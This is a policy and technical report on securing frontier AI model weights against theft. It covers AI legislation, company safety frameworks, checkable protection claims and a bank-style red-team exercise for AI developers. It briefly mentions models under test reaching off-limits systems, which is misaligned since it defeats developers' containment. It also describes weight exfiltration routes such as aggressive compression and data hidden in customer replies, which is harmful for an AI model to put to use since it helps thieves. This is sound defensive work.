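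The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

### Bills in Congress

The federal proposals of 2026 began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) opens with a title on the governance of frontier AI. The draft would have required audits of leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan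 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), he and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from that framework. They introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records.

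The July text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows much of California's framework but makes three changes that matter for model weights. First, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any modification or removal of them, is a critical safety incident even if no one is harmed. January's theft would count as soon as the developer found it.

Second, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and would review them every year. The requirements must address each subject on the bill's list, including cybersecurity for nonpublic weights. The bill does not itself set a weight-security standard, but the official could write something like a control baseline, for instance by requiring every framework to include a register of copies of the weights and two-person approval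 for access. The official could also issue only a list of headings.

Third, outsiders would check the work. A large developer, defined here as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would hire a third party every year to audit whether it complied with its own framework. For the largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would also assess whether the framework, governance and mitigations are adequate, so a developer that complied fully with its framework could still be found to have an inadequate one.

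Under the bill, adequacy depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is a strange way to judge server security, because a very useful model would pass with weaker protection than a less useful one, even if a thief could do the same damage with either.

An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The methods could include an attempt to steal a dummy file. If the Under Secretary expected such an attempt in every plan, adversarial testing would become compulsory for the largest developers even though Congress had not mentioned it. But a verifier might instead propose interviews and document reviews and still receive its licence.

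Reactions to the July text were mostly favourable. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing of frontier AI, praised its "strong auditing provisions" and called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far, while hoping for improvements. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), was less favourable.

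Trahan has since revised the bill, and by early December 2026 there were two other proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

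Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt a model.

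The evaluations that Hashim and colleagues describe mainly test whether a model is dangerous. Assessing whether someone can steal it requires different evidence. The two questions are connected because a developer has most reason to guard a model that the government has refused to let it release. A licensing system that blocks such a model without checking how it is stored would leave the weights on the company's servers, where a thief could still take them. Evaluators who work inside a company would also need their own access, so an insider exercise would have to include accounts like theirs.

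### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company establishes internal controls, has an internal team check them, hires an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and has an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement and ensure that problems are fixed.

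The structure would suit weight security well. The auditor assesses whether controls work, not just whether they exist, and the board committee must ensure that the problems the auditor finds are fixed. But the controls that Mascellino describes are aimed at the models' own capabilities and conduct, such as helping with chemical weapons or hacking into outside systems. That emphasis followed several incidents in which models under test had reached systems that were supposed to be off limits. The controls are somewhat relevant to theft, because a model that can break out of a test environment might also take data with it, but an audit could satisfy the accord without covering theft by people.

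*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies accepted in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired in December may also have no standard to audit against for its first month.

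The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the companies keep the results private unless they choose to share them. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

### What companies have promised

California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. These frameworks show how much discretion a developer has when it writes its own security promises.

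The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired controls with tests most explicitly. It set a security standard, ASL-3, for models above a certain level of capability. The standard was meant to stop attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target the company with novel attacks. Anthropic was to show compliance through independent validation of its threat modelling, audits of a sample of controls, and regular, broadly scoped attacks by expert outside red-teamers. When it applied the standard to its Claude Opus 4 model that month, it said it had more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and limits on how fast data could leave its network.

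OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also tied security controls to a model's capability. A model that reached the "High" threshold needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them during development. The controls included layered defences, restricted access and regular validation by third-party auditors. An audit can include an attack on the system, but it can also consist only of document reviews and interviews, so this commitment is less definite than Anthropic's commitment to use red-teamers.

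Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale. It recommended controls roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with certain attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. But a company that promises *controls* in line with SL3 can argue that it never promised the red-teaming that RAND's benchmark also includes. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because the public gains little if only one company protects its weights.

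xAI's framework of August 2025 made a shorter claim, that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated attacker who does not work for a state from stealing critical information about its models. It has the beginnings of a testable claim, since it specifies an attacker and an outcome. It does not specify the attacker's budget or how anyone would find out whether the claim is true.

All four documents were published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Since then, large developers' published frameworks have been enforceable in California, including any security promises in them. The Attorney General could fairly easily establish whether an outside red team had attacked a company's systems. Proving that the company's security was not "sufficient" against a motivated attacker would take far more work, unless a theft had already shown that it was inadequate.

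### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure rules can point out that the subject is unsettled, even among RAND's experts. A legislature that wrote a list of controls into a statute in 2025 might have required measures that were obsolete by 2027, or that slowed research without stopping anyone. With disclosure, each company can try its own approach, and the better practices can become the industry's norm. California's legislature made a version of this argument in SB 53's findings, where it cited using transparency to align incentives and recognise leading practices, and not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The delay in its proposed audits also shows a practical difficulty, which is that requiring skilled testers before there are enough of them will lead to many unskilled tests.

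Disclosure has also made voluntary statements enforceable. A company that quietly skips a promised red-team exercise now risks a lawsuit, whereas before 2026 it risked embarrassment. In California, the employees most likely to notice have legal protection if they report it.

Those who want minimum standards reply that the developer still decides what to promise. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft, which is why RAND preferred concrete lists. The penalties make the problem worse because they punish companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is also small compared with the cost of the security it is supposed to encourage.

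Disclosure works best where outsiders can check what they read. If a company publishes a claim about how often its model gives dangerous answers, independent researchers can test the model and publish what they find, but they can't lawfully test its security by trying to steal the weights. Customers are unlikely to notice bad security until after a theft, and perhaps not even then, since the service they pay for keeps working. Disclosure therefore puts little pressure on companies to protect their weights, and the case for a required minimum is stronger for weight security than for most other subjects in these frameworks.

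The objection that nobody knows the right controls applies mainly to the highest levels, where RAND's experts disagreed most. A minimum standard could require the measures up to SL3 and a periodic attack by a qualified outside team, and leave SL4 and SL5 to the companies and the government until the evidence improves. It could also drop the condition that an incident must cause injury before developers have to report it, which would add little burden for them and would not require agreement on any control. The EU's Code already does much of this for companies that sign it, but regulators would have to define a qualified team and a serious attempt before red-team results could be compared across companies.

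## Writing protection claims that can be checked and attacked

Outsiders can check little when a developer announces only that "we meet SL3". The developer may mean that it has adopted the measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark, or that its systems would stop the gangs and insiders in the OC3 class, but adopting the measures does not guarantee that the systems would stop those attackers. The announcement also doesn't specify which model and copies it covers, or for how long. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same shorthand. For instance, it requires a company to meet "the RAND SL3 security goal" before developing a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. It then leaves a blank for the company to describe its goal and measures.

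In a protection claim, the developer states precisely what it protects, where, from whom, for how long and under what assumptions. The developer also specifies in advance which results would prove the claim wrong.

### What a claim has to name

Suppose a developer has a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes, or GB) at 16 bits per number. The developer's claim might look like this.

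| Part | Vague wording | Wording that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Our model weights | The weights of this model, including any compressed or partial copy of 62.5 GB or more |
| Places | Our secure infrastructure | The training, research and customer-serving clusters, the backups and two named cloud data centres, as listed in a dated register |
| Attacker | Sophisticated attackers | Ten experienced professionals with $1 million and six months; or one employee or contractor with a researcher's access |
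| Period | None given | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Assumptions | None given | No two insiders work together; the chips' encryption works as the maker describes; copies smaller than 62.5 GB are of little use |
| Refuting result | None given | Testers within those limits get 62.5 GB of dummy data out; or somebody finds a copy missing from the register; or the output that the rules permit would give the attacker 62.5 GB |

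At 4 bits per number, the model takes up 250 GB. The limit of 62.5 GB is a quarter of that size and follows RAND's warnings about compressed and partial copies.

Before any testing starts, the developer should decide which test results would refute a protection claim. If it waits until the testers have succeeded, it will be tempted to argue that the attack was unrealistic.

The claim needs an end date because the evidence for it becomes outdated. Under METR's template, protection lasts until the developer securely deletes the weights or openly releases them, which could take years. In that time the developer will make new copies of the weights, hire new people and replace much of its software. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to re-approve its stricter safeguards at least once a year.

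### Building a security case

A security case is a structured argument that links a protection claim to controls, and those controls to evidence. It adapts the safety case, which engineers use to argue that a plant or an aircraft is safe enough to operate. The developer breaks the claim into smaller statements, each narrow enough to check, and explains why the claim must be true if all of them are. A list of controls lacks that explanation, so a reader can't tell what would follow if a control failed.

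The developer first lists every copy of the weights, including backups, snapshots and copies in the five settings that RAND considers, which range from training to another organisation's premises. It then lists the routes to each copy. Combining the five settings with RAND's nine categories of attack gives 45 combinations. Many need only a line of text, but a developer that has thought hard about stolen passwords in its research cluster may find that it has never considered a bribed technician at a partner's data centre.

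Next, the developer assigns controls to each route and writes down what each control must achieve. Naming the control is not enough, because the requirement must be specific enough that the control could fail to meet it. For an output limit, the requirement could be that less than 62.5 GB leaves the research cluster in any six months, across all accounts and connections.

Finally, the developer chooses a check for each requirement. A document check is enough when a contract, design or calculation can show whether the requirement is met. A technical check suits facts about machines, such as their current settings or the files they hold. The developer needs an adversarial test when a clever person might get around a control that is present and correctly set. Part of the resulting table might look like this.

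| Route | Control | What it must achieve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher runs code on the weights and sends out the results | Output limit | Less than 62.5 GB leaves in any six months, in total | Calculation, settings check and exfiltration test |
| A thief finds a forgotten snapshot | Ban on unregistered copies | No copy exists outside the register | Technical: search all storage, including storage the register omits |
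| An engineer changes the code that handles the weights | Approval by two people | Nobody can put such a change into use alone | Adversarial: a tester tries it from one engineer's account |
| A cloud technician opens a server | Encryption of the weights while in use | A person holding the machine cannot read them | Adversarial: specialists attack a sample machine |
| A criminal threatens an employee | Limits on each person's access | No one person can hand over a useful copy | Document: work out what each role could hand over |

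The tests in the third column can reveal weaknesses that the checks miss. RAND warns that two-person approval is worthless if the software has a "force submit" feature or if an engineer can edit the files directly, so the tester should try both. RAND also noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet protect against physical attacks, so an assessor who confirmed only that a developer had switched it on would have learned little about whether it could stop the technician.

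METR's template includes three questions about any safeguard: how far it works as planned, how far someone can get around it or disable it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. It also bases the depth of testing on how much the developer's decision relies on the safeguard. For example, a developer that relies only on the output limit in the table above to stop a dishonest researcher should test that limit harder than one that also blocks every unapproved program.

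The case also needs an argument that the table is complete, which will often be the weakest part of the case. Every row can pass while a thief uses a route that nobody listed. Letting testers look for routes outside the table reduces this risk but can't remove it. METR's template acknowledges that methods for building and criticising safety cases are still limited, especially for automated AI research and for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Theft is easier to make a case about because it has a definite outcome, but the table can still miss a route.

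### An output limit that works and a claim that fails

The first row of the table is worth calculating in full. RAND's SL3 benchmark lets authorised researchers run any code on the weights, provided the secure environment limits the total output, for example to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. RAND illustrates this with a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. To give individual researchers more flexibility, it also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month each, with a hard cap on the number of accounts, such as 50.

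| Limit | Output per year | Share of 1 TB | Time to take 250 GB | Time to take 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour in total | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 71 years | 18 years |
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | 1.2% | 21 years | 5 years |
| 1 GB a month each, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months | About five and a half weeks |

The hourly limit easily supports the claim, but the quota for 50 accounts, which comes from the same passage of the same benchmark, does not. A developer could implement the quota perfectly, and its claim would still be false. The outside team in the claim has six months, so it would need to take over only 11 of the 50 accounts to collect 66 GB without any account exceeding its allowance. A lone researcher with one account would need about five years, so the quota does protect against that person.

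Even the estimate of five and a half weeks holds only if the data leaves at a steady rate. If the quotas reset on the first of the month and nothing limits transfer speed, someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take 50 GB on the last day of one month and the remaining 12.5 GB the next day. If a developer gave a 1 GB quota to each of the 100 people SL3 allows output-limited access, the rate would double.

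The three kinds of check would find different things here:

- A document check would confirm that the policy sets a quota and caps the accounts. An assessor who stopped there would record the control as present. One who multiplied 50 accounts by 12 months would find the flaw in a minute, without touching a computer.
- A configuration check, which compares the actual settings with the policy, would show whether 50 accounts have quotas or 70, whether former employees' accounts still work, and whether the limit covers every connection. It would also catch mistakes in units. RAND itself describes 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits per second, when the correct figure is about 890. It probably meant bytes, since 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes per second. An engineer who made the opposite mistake, and entered a limit in bytes that the policy gave in bits, would let out eight times as much as intended.
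- An exfiltration test would show whether someone can beat the meter, perhaps by hiding data in error messages or by opening a second connection that nobody counts. But if the meter works, the testers will get out exactly the 1 GB that each account's quota allows. Their report will say that the limit held, which is true, and the claim will still be false.

The most expensive of the three checks could therefore miss a fault that simple arithmetic reveals, although the arithmetic can't reveal a connection that nobody counted.

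The developer can repair the claim in three ways. It can cut the quota to 200 megabytes (MB) a month, which limits the 50 accounts to a combined 60 GB in six months but leaves almost no margin. It can put one cap on the whole cluster. Or it can keep the quota and claim protection only against a lone researcher. Following all of RAND's advice at once would be much stricter. One percent a year of 62.5 GB is 625 MB, or about 1 MB a month for each of 50 researchers, which is a thousandth of the quota in RAND's example. RAND's experts disagreed over whether such limits are compatible with normal research.

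Moving to SL4 would not solve the problem either. SL4 extends the limit to every connection and enforces it in hardware, but its example limit is 5 percent of the weights' size per year. If the developer calculated this from the full terabyte, 50 GB could leave each year, and 62.5 GB could leave in 15 months.

All these figures assume that a copy smaller than 62.5 GB is little use. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could compress a model 16 to 100 times with little loss. Ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Compressing the whole terabyte 16 times shrinks it to 62.5 GB, and compressing it 100 times shrinks it to 10 GB. Fifty accounts could send out 10 GB in six days, though under the limit of 400 KB an hour it would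 still take almost three years. The paper's main tests used small models, so the higher ratios may not carry over to a frontier model. The developer should still write the assumed size into its claim and recalculate when better compression appears. RAND also warns that rate limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

Brown and colleagues also consider an attack that a quota for researchers would not stop. An intruder who already controls the servers that answer customers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies to fake accounts. Replies containing pictures, audio or video can hide far more data than text replies can. The security case therefore needs a separate row for customer traffic, with its own limit.

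Slowing a leak also protects the developer only if somebody notices it. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. At that rate, a theft lasting five months has about an 86 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it in time, the developer would need a daily detection chance of about 1.5 percent. If a claim relies on the developer spotting a slow theft, the security case needs a row for monitoring, with a required detection time that testers can try to beat.

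### Claims that leave out the weakest copy

A claim can name the kinds of attacker it covers and still leave unclear who belongs to each kind. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams but not against "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defined as insiders who have access, or can request it, to systems that process model weights. Habryka, a critic writing on the forum LessWrong, asked how this applied to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. He argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with backing from senior executives, could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. If the team's members counted as outsiders, the promise covered them, and he doubted that Anthropic could keep it. The promise excluded them if they counted as insiders, but he and the people he consulted took "insiders"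 to mean Anthropic's own staff.

Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied the standard in cloud environments as everywhere else. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said the scenario was out of scope, because he counted people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders. He had understood the footnote to mean access to the weights themselves and did not know why it referred to systems. Habryka estimated that the footnote's wording could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access. Both considered such a theft unlikely. No red team could have settled what the policy covered, but a list of which organisations and roles counted as insiders and which did not would have. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer version.

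Anyone who relies on a claim that a company "meets its security standard" also needs to know which version it met, because the standard can change. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days later, it announced that it had put the standard into effect for Claude Opus 4, as *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May.

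A protection claim can easily leave out research copies of the weights, because many research tools don't meet the security rules. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give full access to the weights and so don't use any of the kinds of interface SL3 approves. A developer could exempt those tools and truthfully say that its "production weights" meet SL3, while keeping a complete copy in the research cluster under weaker rules. A claim about "employees" can similarly leave out contractors who do the same work with the same access.

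Other claims are so loose that no test could refute them. Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but it didn't quantify "highly" or "most", or state what red-team result would count as failure. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that could develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. If a criminal gang had stolen the weights with such a flaw, the company could have argued that the gang must have been one of the ten. Defining the attacker by people, money, time and starting access rules out that argument, because a team that succeeds within those limits refutes the claim whatever technique it used.

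## Running an adversarial test on an AI developer's systems

The EU has a set procedure for test attacks on banks' systems, but none for AI developers' systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires large banks and some other financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", which is a red-team exercise despite its name. Article 26 of the act, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test on live systems at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval for a particular firm.

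The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the steps and deadlines. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook from the European Central Bank (ECB), gives practical instructions. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that only DORA and the regulation are binding.

| Step | Time allowed or expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months from the authority's notice | A scope that the board has approved, and a team |
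| Threat intelligence | About 4 weeks | At least three attack scenarios |
| Test plan | 2 to 3 weeks | Planned routes, rules and help for the testers |
| Active attack | At least 12 weeks | Goals reached or missed, with a log of every action |
| Testers' report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack | What worked, what failed and why |
| Defenders' report and joint replay | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack | What the defenders noticed and missed |
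| Summary and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting both reports | Who will fix what, and by when |

The 12 weeks cover the attack but not the planning or the report writing. The phases listed in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) add up to 60 to 63 weeks, so a bank spends about 14 months on the whole test.

An AI developer could follow the same steps with some changes. One example is the developer that claims protection against ten professionals with $1 million and six months, and that puts the smallest useful copy of its weights at 62.5 GB.

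### A secret kept by a few people

A small control team inside the bank runs the test. Only that team, the board, the outside specialists and the authority know about it. The European Commission wants this secrecy because security staff who expect an attack are likely to be more alert than on a normal day.

The defenders will treat the testers as real criminals, so the control team needs to hear quickly about anything the defenders notice. The ECB wants the control team to intervene only if the defenders' response would cause harm or involve outsiders, such as when they are about to shut down critical servers or call the police. At an AI developer, defenders who saw the dummy file leaving might halt an expensive training run or report a theft to the EU's AI Office, so someone on the control team needs the authority to stop them from doing either.

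The control team also has to distinguish the testers from a real intruder who attacks during the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) therefore tells testers to give the team the internet domains, email addresses and file fingerprints they plan to use. If an alert doesn't match this list, the control team should consider whether the attack is real.

All this takes a lot of senior staff time. The ECB's weekly estimates total 412 to 954 hours for the team's leader and 248 to 528 hours for each of the other members. The team should be as small as possible, but an AI developer would probably need to include someone who runs the research cluster and someone from its cloud provider.

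The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate to each test. The test manager checks the bank's choices and can object to them, but doesn't run the test. The bank can't start the attack until the authority has approved the scope, the threat intelligence and the test plan. If the bank warns its defenders, the authority can refuse to recognise the test. No such authority oversees tests at AI developers. A developer could hire an independent test manager and write the same powers into the contract, but it would then be paying the person meant to restrain it.

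### Objective, threat intelligence and team

To set the scope, a bank lists all its critical functions, such as payments, and explains why it has left any out of the test. For each system in scope, it chooses at least one "flag", a concrete goal such as reaching a particular database. An AI developer can instead start from its register of copies of the model weights and place a dummy weights file next to each copy as the flag.

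The ECB says its tests have no pass or fail and are meant to help the bank learn. An AI developer needs a verdict as well as lessons, because it has stated which results would refute its protection claim. The verdict gives its staff more reason to narrow the scope or warn the defenders, so an independent test manager is even more important than at a bank.

An outside firm then studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, employees' posts that reveal useful details, vulnerable software, ways into the buildings and information for sale on criminal markets. It then proposes attack scenarios based on what it found, and the control team's leader picks at least three. One may be speculative, so a test of an AI developer could include a technique that nobody has yet used against model weights.

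A bank's scenarios must include a loss of service, a corruption of data and a leak. A developer that copied this rule might devote only one of its three scenarios to theft. It could instead make all three about theft, for example by a criminal gang that breaks into the research cluster from the internet, a technician who opens a server at a cloud data centre, and a researcher who misuses legitimate access. The researcher scenario calls for an insider exercise.

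Article 27 of DORA, in Hannes Snellman's *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT*, requires testers "of the highest suitability and reputability". The European Commission's regulation sets the minimum outside team at a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each. Those three people would put in 36 person-weeks over 12 weeks, while the ten attackers in the developer's claim would put in 260 over six months. The developer must therefore hire a much larger team for longer, or give a small team enough help to make up the difference.

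Neither option would be enough to support a claim that a developer could stop a state, because few testers have the experience to imitate one. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet the criteria if it reduces the resulting risks and records how. A developer that can't find testers able to imitate a state should record that too, and should not present the test as evidence that it could stop one.

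Some banks may use their own staff as testers but must use outsiders for every third test, and the most significant banks must always use outsiders. The ECB worries that internal testers know what the defenders can detect. But an AI developer's staff know its unusual hardware and software better than most hired testers will. The ECB suggests adding an experienced outside test leader to internal teams, which would let a developer use that knowledge without relying entirely on its own people.

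### What the testers know and where they start

Testers who have to find out everything for themselves could spend most of a 12-week test on research. The ECB reports that banks learn more when they give the testers more relevant information. It limits this to information that an advanced attacker with more time and no legal or ethical restraints could have obtained.

The team's starting point matters as much as the information it has. A team that starts on the public internet can test the whole route to the weights, but any defences beyond the point where it is stopped go untested. Starting the team with an internal account ensures that it tests some of the inner defences.

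| Knowledge and start | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None, outside | Closest to a stranger's attack; tests whether defenders notice the break-in | Research uses up time, and the team may never get near the weights |
| Full, outside | The team can go straight to the weakest entrances, so failure to get in is better evidence | Outsiders receive a map of the defences; the inner layers may remain untested |
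| None, inside | Shows what an intruder with one stolen account could discover, perhaps including a forgotten copy | No evidence on how hard it is to get in; much searching |
| Full, inside | The most thorough test of the last defences in the time available | No evidence on the outer defences; a dishonest tester could do the most harm |

A developer that can run only one of these tests should usually give the testers full knowledge and start them inside its systems. Every thief who attacks over the network has to get the data out, however they got in, so a weakness at that step affects the largest number of attacks. If well-informed testers can't get the data out, that is also better evidence of security than the failure of a team that spent ten weeks looking for the right server. The developer would still need other evidence that it could detect a break-in.

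Banks can combine both starting points. The testers begin outside, with a deadline for each stage. If they miss one, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. Their report must list every leg-up. Reaching a flag after a leg-up shows that the remaining defences failed, but not that an attacker would have got that far alone.

The ECB does not allow leg-ups that disable security controls or lead directly to the flag. This keeps a bank's test realistic, but it rules out the layer-by-layer testing that RAND asks for, so the developer needs separate tests for that.

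### Rules of engagement

Before the attack starts, the testers and the control team agree on which techniques are allowed, how far the testers may deceive employees, and how to protect people's privacy. Under the European Commission's regulation, testers may not destroy equipment without permission, change systems in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupt critical functions, attack systems outside the scope or disclose the results without authorisation. The ECB also rules out blackmail, threats and bribes. Afterwards the testers must remove any software they planted and securely delete the passwords they captured.

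An AI developer should add a rule that testers never copy real weights. If testers reach a real weight file, they should record that they could have read it, tell the control team and stop. Otherwise the test could create another unprotected copy on the testers' own machines.

Tests on research clusters need their own limits because many people share the clusters. Testers could slow down other people's experiments or come across unpublished results, so the plan should cap their computing power and specify which files they may open. A replica with little activity would be easier to manage, but attackers may be much harder to spot on a real cluster, where researchers do many unusual things.

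Interruptions are a bigger problem during training. Banks can set "freeze periods" when testers leave certain systems alone, such as while staff prepare quarterly accounts. A training run can last for months, so a freeze for the whole run might exclude the cluster from the entire test while it is saving new copies of the weights. A better compromise is to let testers log in and look around on the real machines but try anything disruptive on a smaller replica. The replica may lack the shortcuts and forgotten permissions on the real cluster, so a failed attack there is weaker evidence that the real cluster is secure.

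Testing rented hardware requires the cloud provider's agreement. Article 26 makes a bank responsible for getting its providers to take part. If a test might harm a provider's other customers, several financial firms can share one "pooled" test, in which the provider hires the testers and one of the firms directs them. AI developers that rent from the same cloud company could arrange something similar by contract. But one developer would be directing an attack on data centres that hold its competitors' weights, so it might be better for a neutral organisation to direct the test.

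### The attack

During the attack, the testers report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week, and the ECB recommends daily contact in critical phases. If one route fails, the testers are supposed to find another, as a real attacker would, but changes to the plan need approval.

If the defenders catch the testers, the test can continue. The control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the test manager has to agree. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work together openly for the remaining time. That time still counts towards the 12 weeks, so an assessor should check how many of those weeks were secret.

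The control team can pause or stop the attack at any time if it threatens to damage a system. If the testers find a critical flaw, the control team can have it repaired immediately, provided it consults the test manager and disturbs the test as little as possible. An AI developer should always treat a flaw that exposes real weights as critical, since real thieves could find it while the test continues.

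### Getting dummy weights out

An exfiltration test can be the final stage of a red-team exercise or a separate test that starts inside the developer's systems. In a manual test, the specialists try to send a dummy file to a server that the developer controls.

The dummy file has to resemble real weights in the ways that affect the result. It needs the same permissions, encryption and monitoring as the real file. Its contents should also be hard to compress. A file full of zeros shrinks to almost nothing, so testers could get it past an output limit that would have stopped real weights.

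Each dummy also carries a hidden marker, a pattern that appears nowhere else. Finding the marker on the receiving server proves that the file got out, and using a different marker for each location shows which copy leaked. The defenders should not know the markers, because monitoring software that searches for them will catch the dummy but might miss real weights.

The files are also so large that the testers may run out of time before they have moved enough data. Suppose they need eight weeks to reach the dummy file and then send out 5 GB a week. After 12 weeks they have 20 GB, well below the 62.5 GB in the protection claim. But the attackers in the claim have 26 weeks, and at the same speed they would have taken 90 GB, so the result refutes the claim. The developer should put this calculation into the test plan before the test starts.

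In an automated test of an isolated network, a program inside the network repeatedly tries to contact a server outside it. If any message arrives, the isolation has failed. The program can run for months at little cost and can catch a connection that someone opens by mistake between red-team exercises. But it tries only the routes its programmers thought of, so it can't replace people who look for new ones.

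A lack of messages from the program is reassuring only if the program still works, and it could have crashed months ago. The developer should regularly run it on a separate network with a deliberate gap and confirm that the outside server receives its message. The developer should also ensure that the program can send only its fixed marker and has no access to real weights, so that a thief who takes it over gains nothing useful.

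Systems that serve customers can't pass this kind of test because they have to be connected. RAND notes that common uses of frontier models require them to be highly available online. On these systems, the program should use only unapproved routes. The developer needs a different check for approved routes, such as measuring how much dummy data the testers can hide in ordinary replies.

### Replay, repair and retest

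The defenders learn about the test once the attack is over. The testers then have four weeks to submit their report, which covers the routes that failed as well as those that worked. The defenders add the alerts they saw at each step. Both sides go through the whole attack together within ten weeks of its end.

The replay can reveal more than the list of flags does. For example, if it shows that the defenders took nine days to notice data leaving, the developer can compare this with the detection time in its security case. The two sides also discuss what the testers could have done with more time and money. This discussion should cover the difference between the 12-week test and the six-month attack described in the claim, though the testers' answers will be judgements rather than test results.

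The bank then writes a repair plan that gives, for each weakness, the underlying cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of not fixing it. Once the authority has approved the plan and a summary of the findings, it issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The European Commission's regulation doesn't require a retest first, so a bank can receive its attestation while the route the testers used is still open.

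That order is unsuitable for a protection claim. Once testers have refuted the claim, the developer should withdraw it until a retest shows that the repair works. The testers should repeat the route that succeeded and then try variations, because a repair may block only the exact steps they took. If they got data out through a connection that nobody had counted, the developer has to close it, find out why nobody counted it, and check whether there are others.

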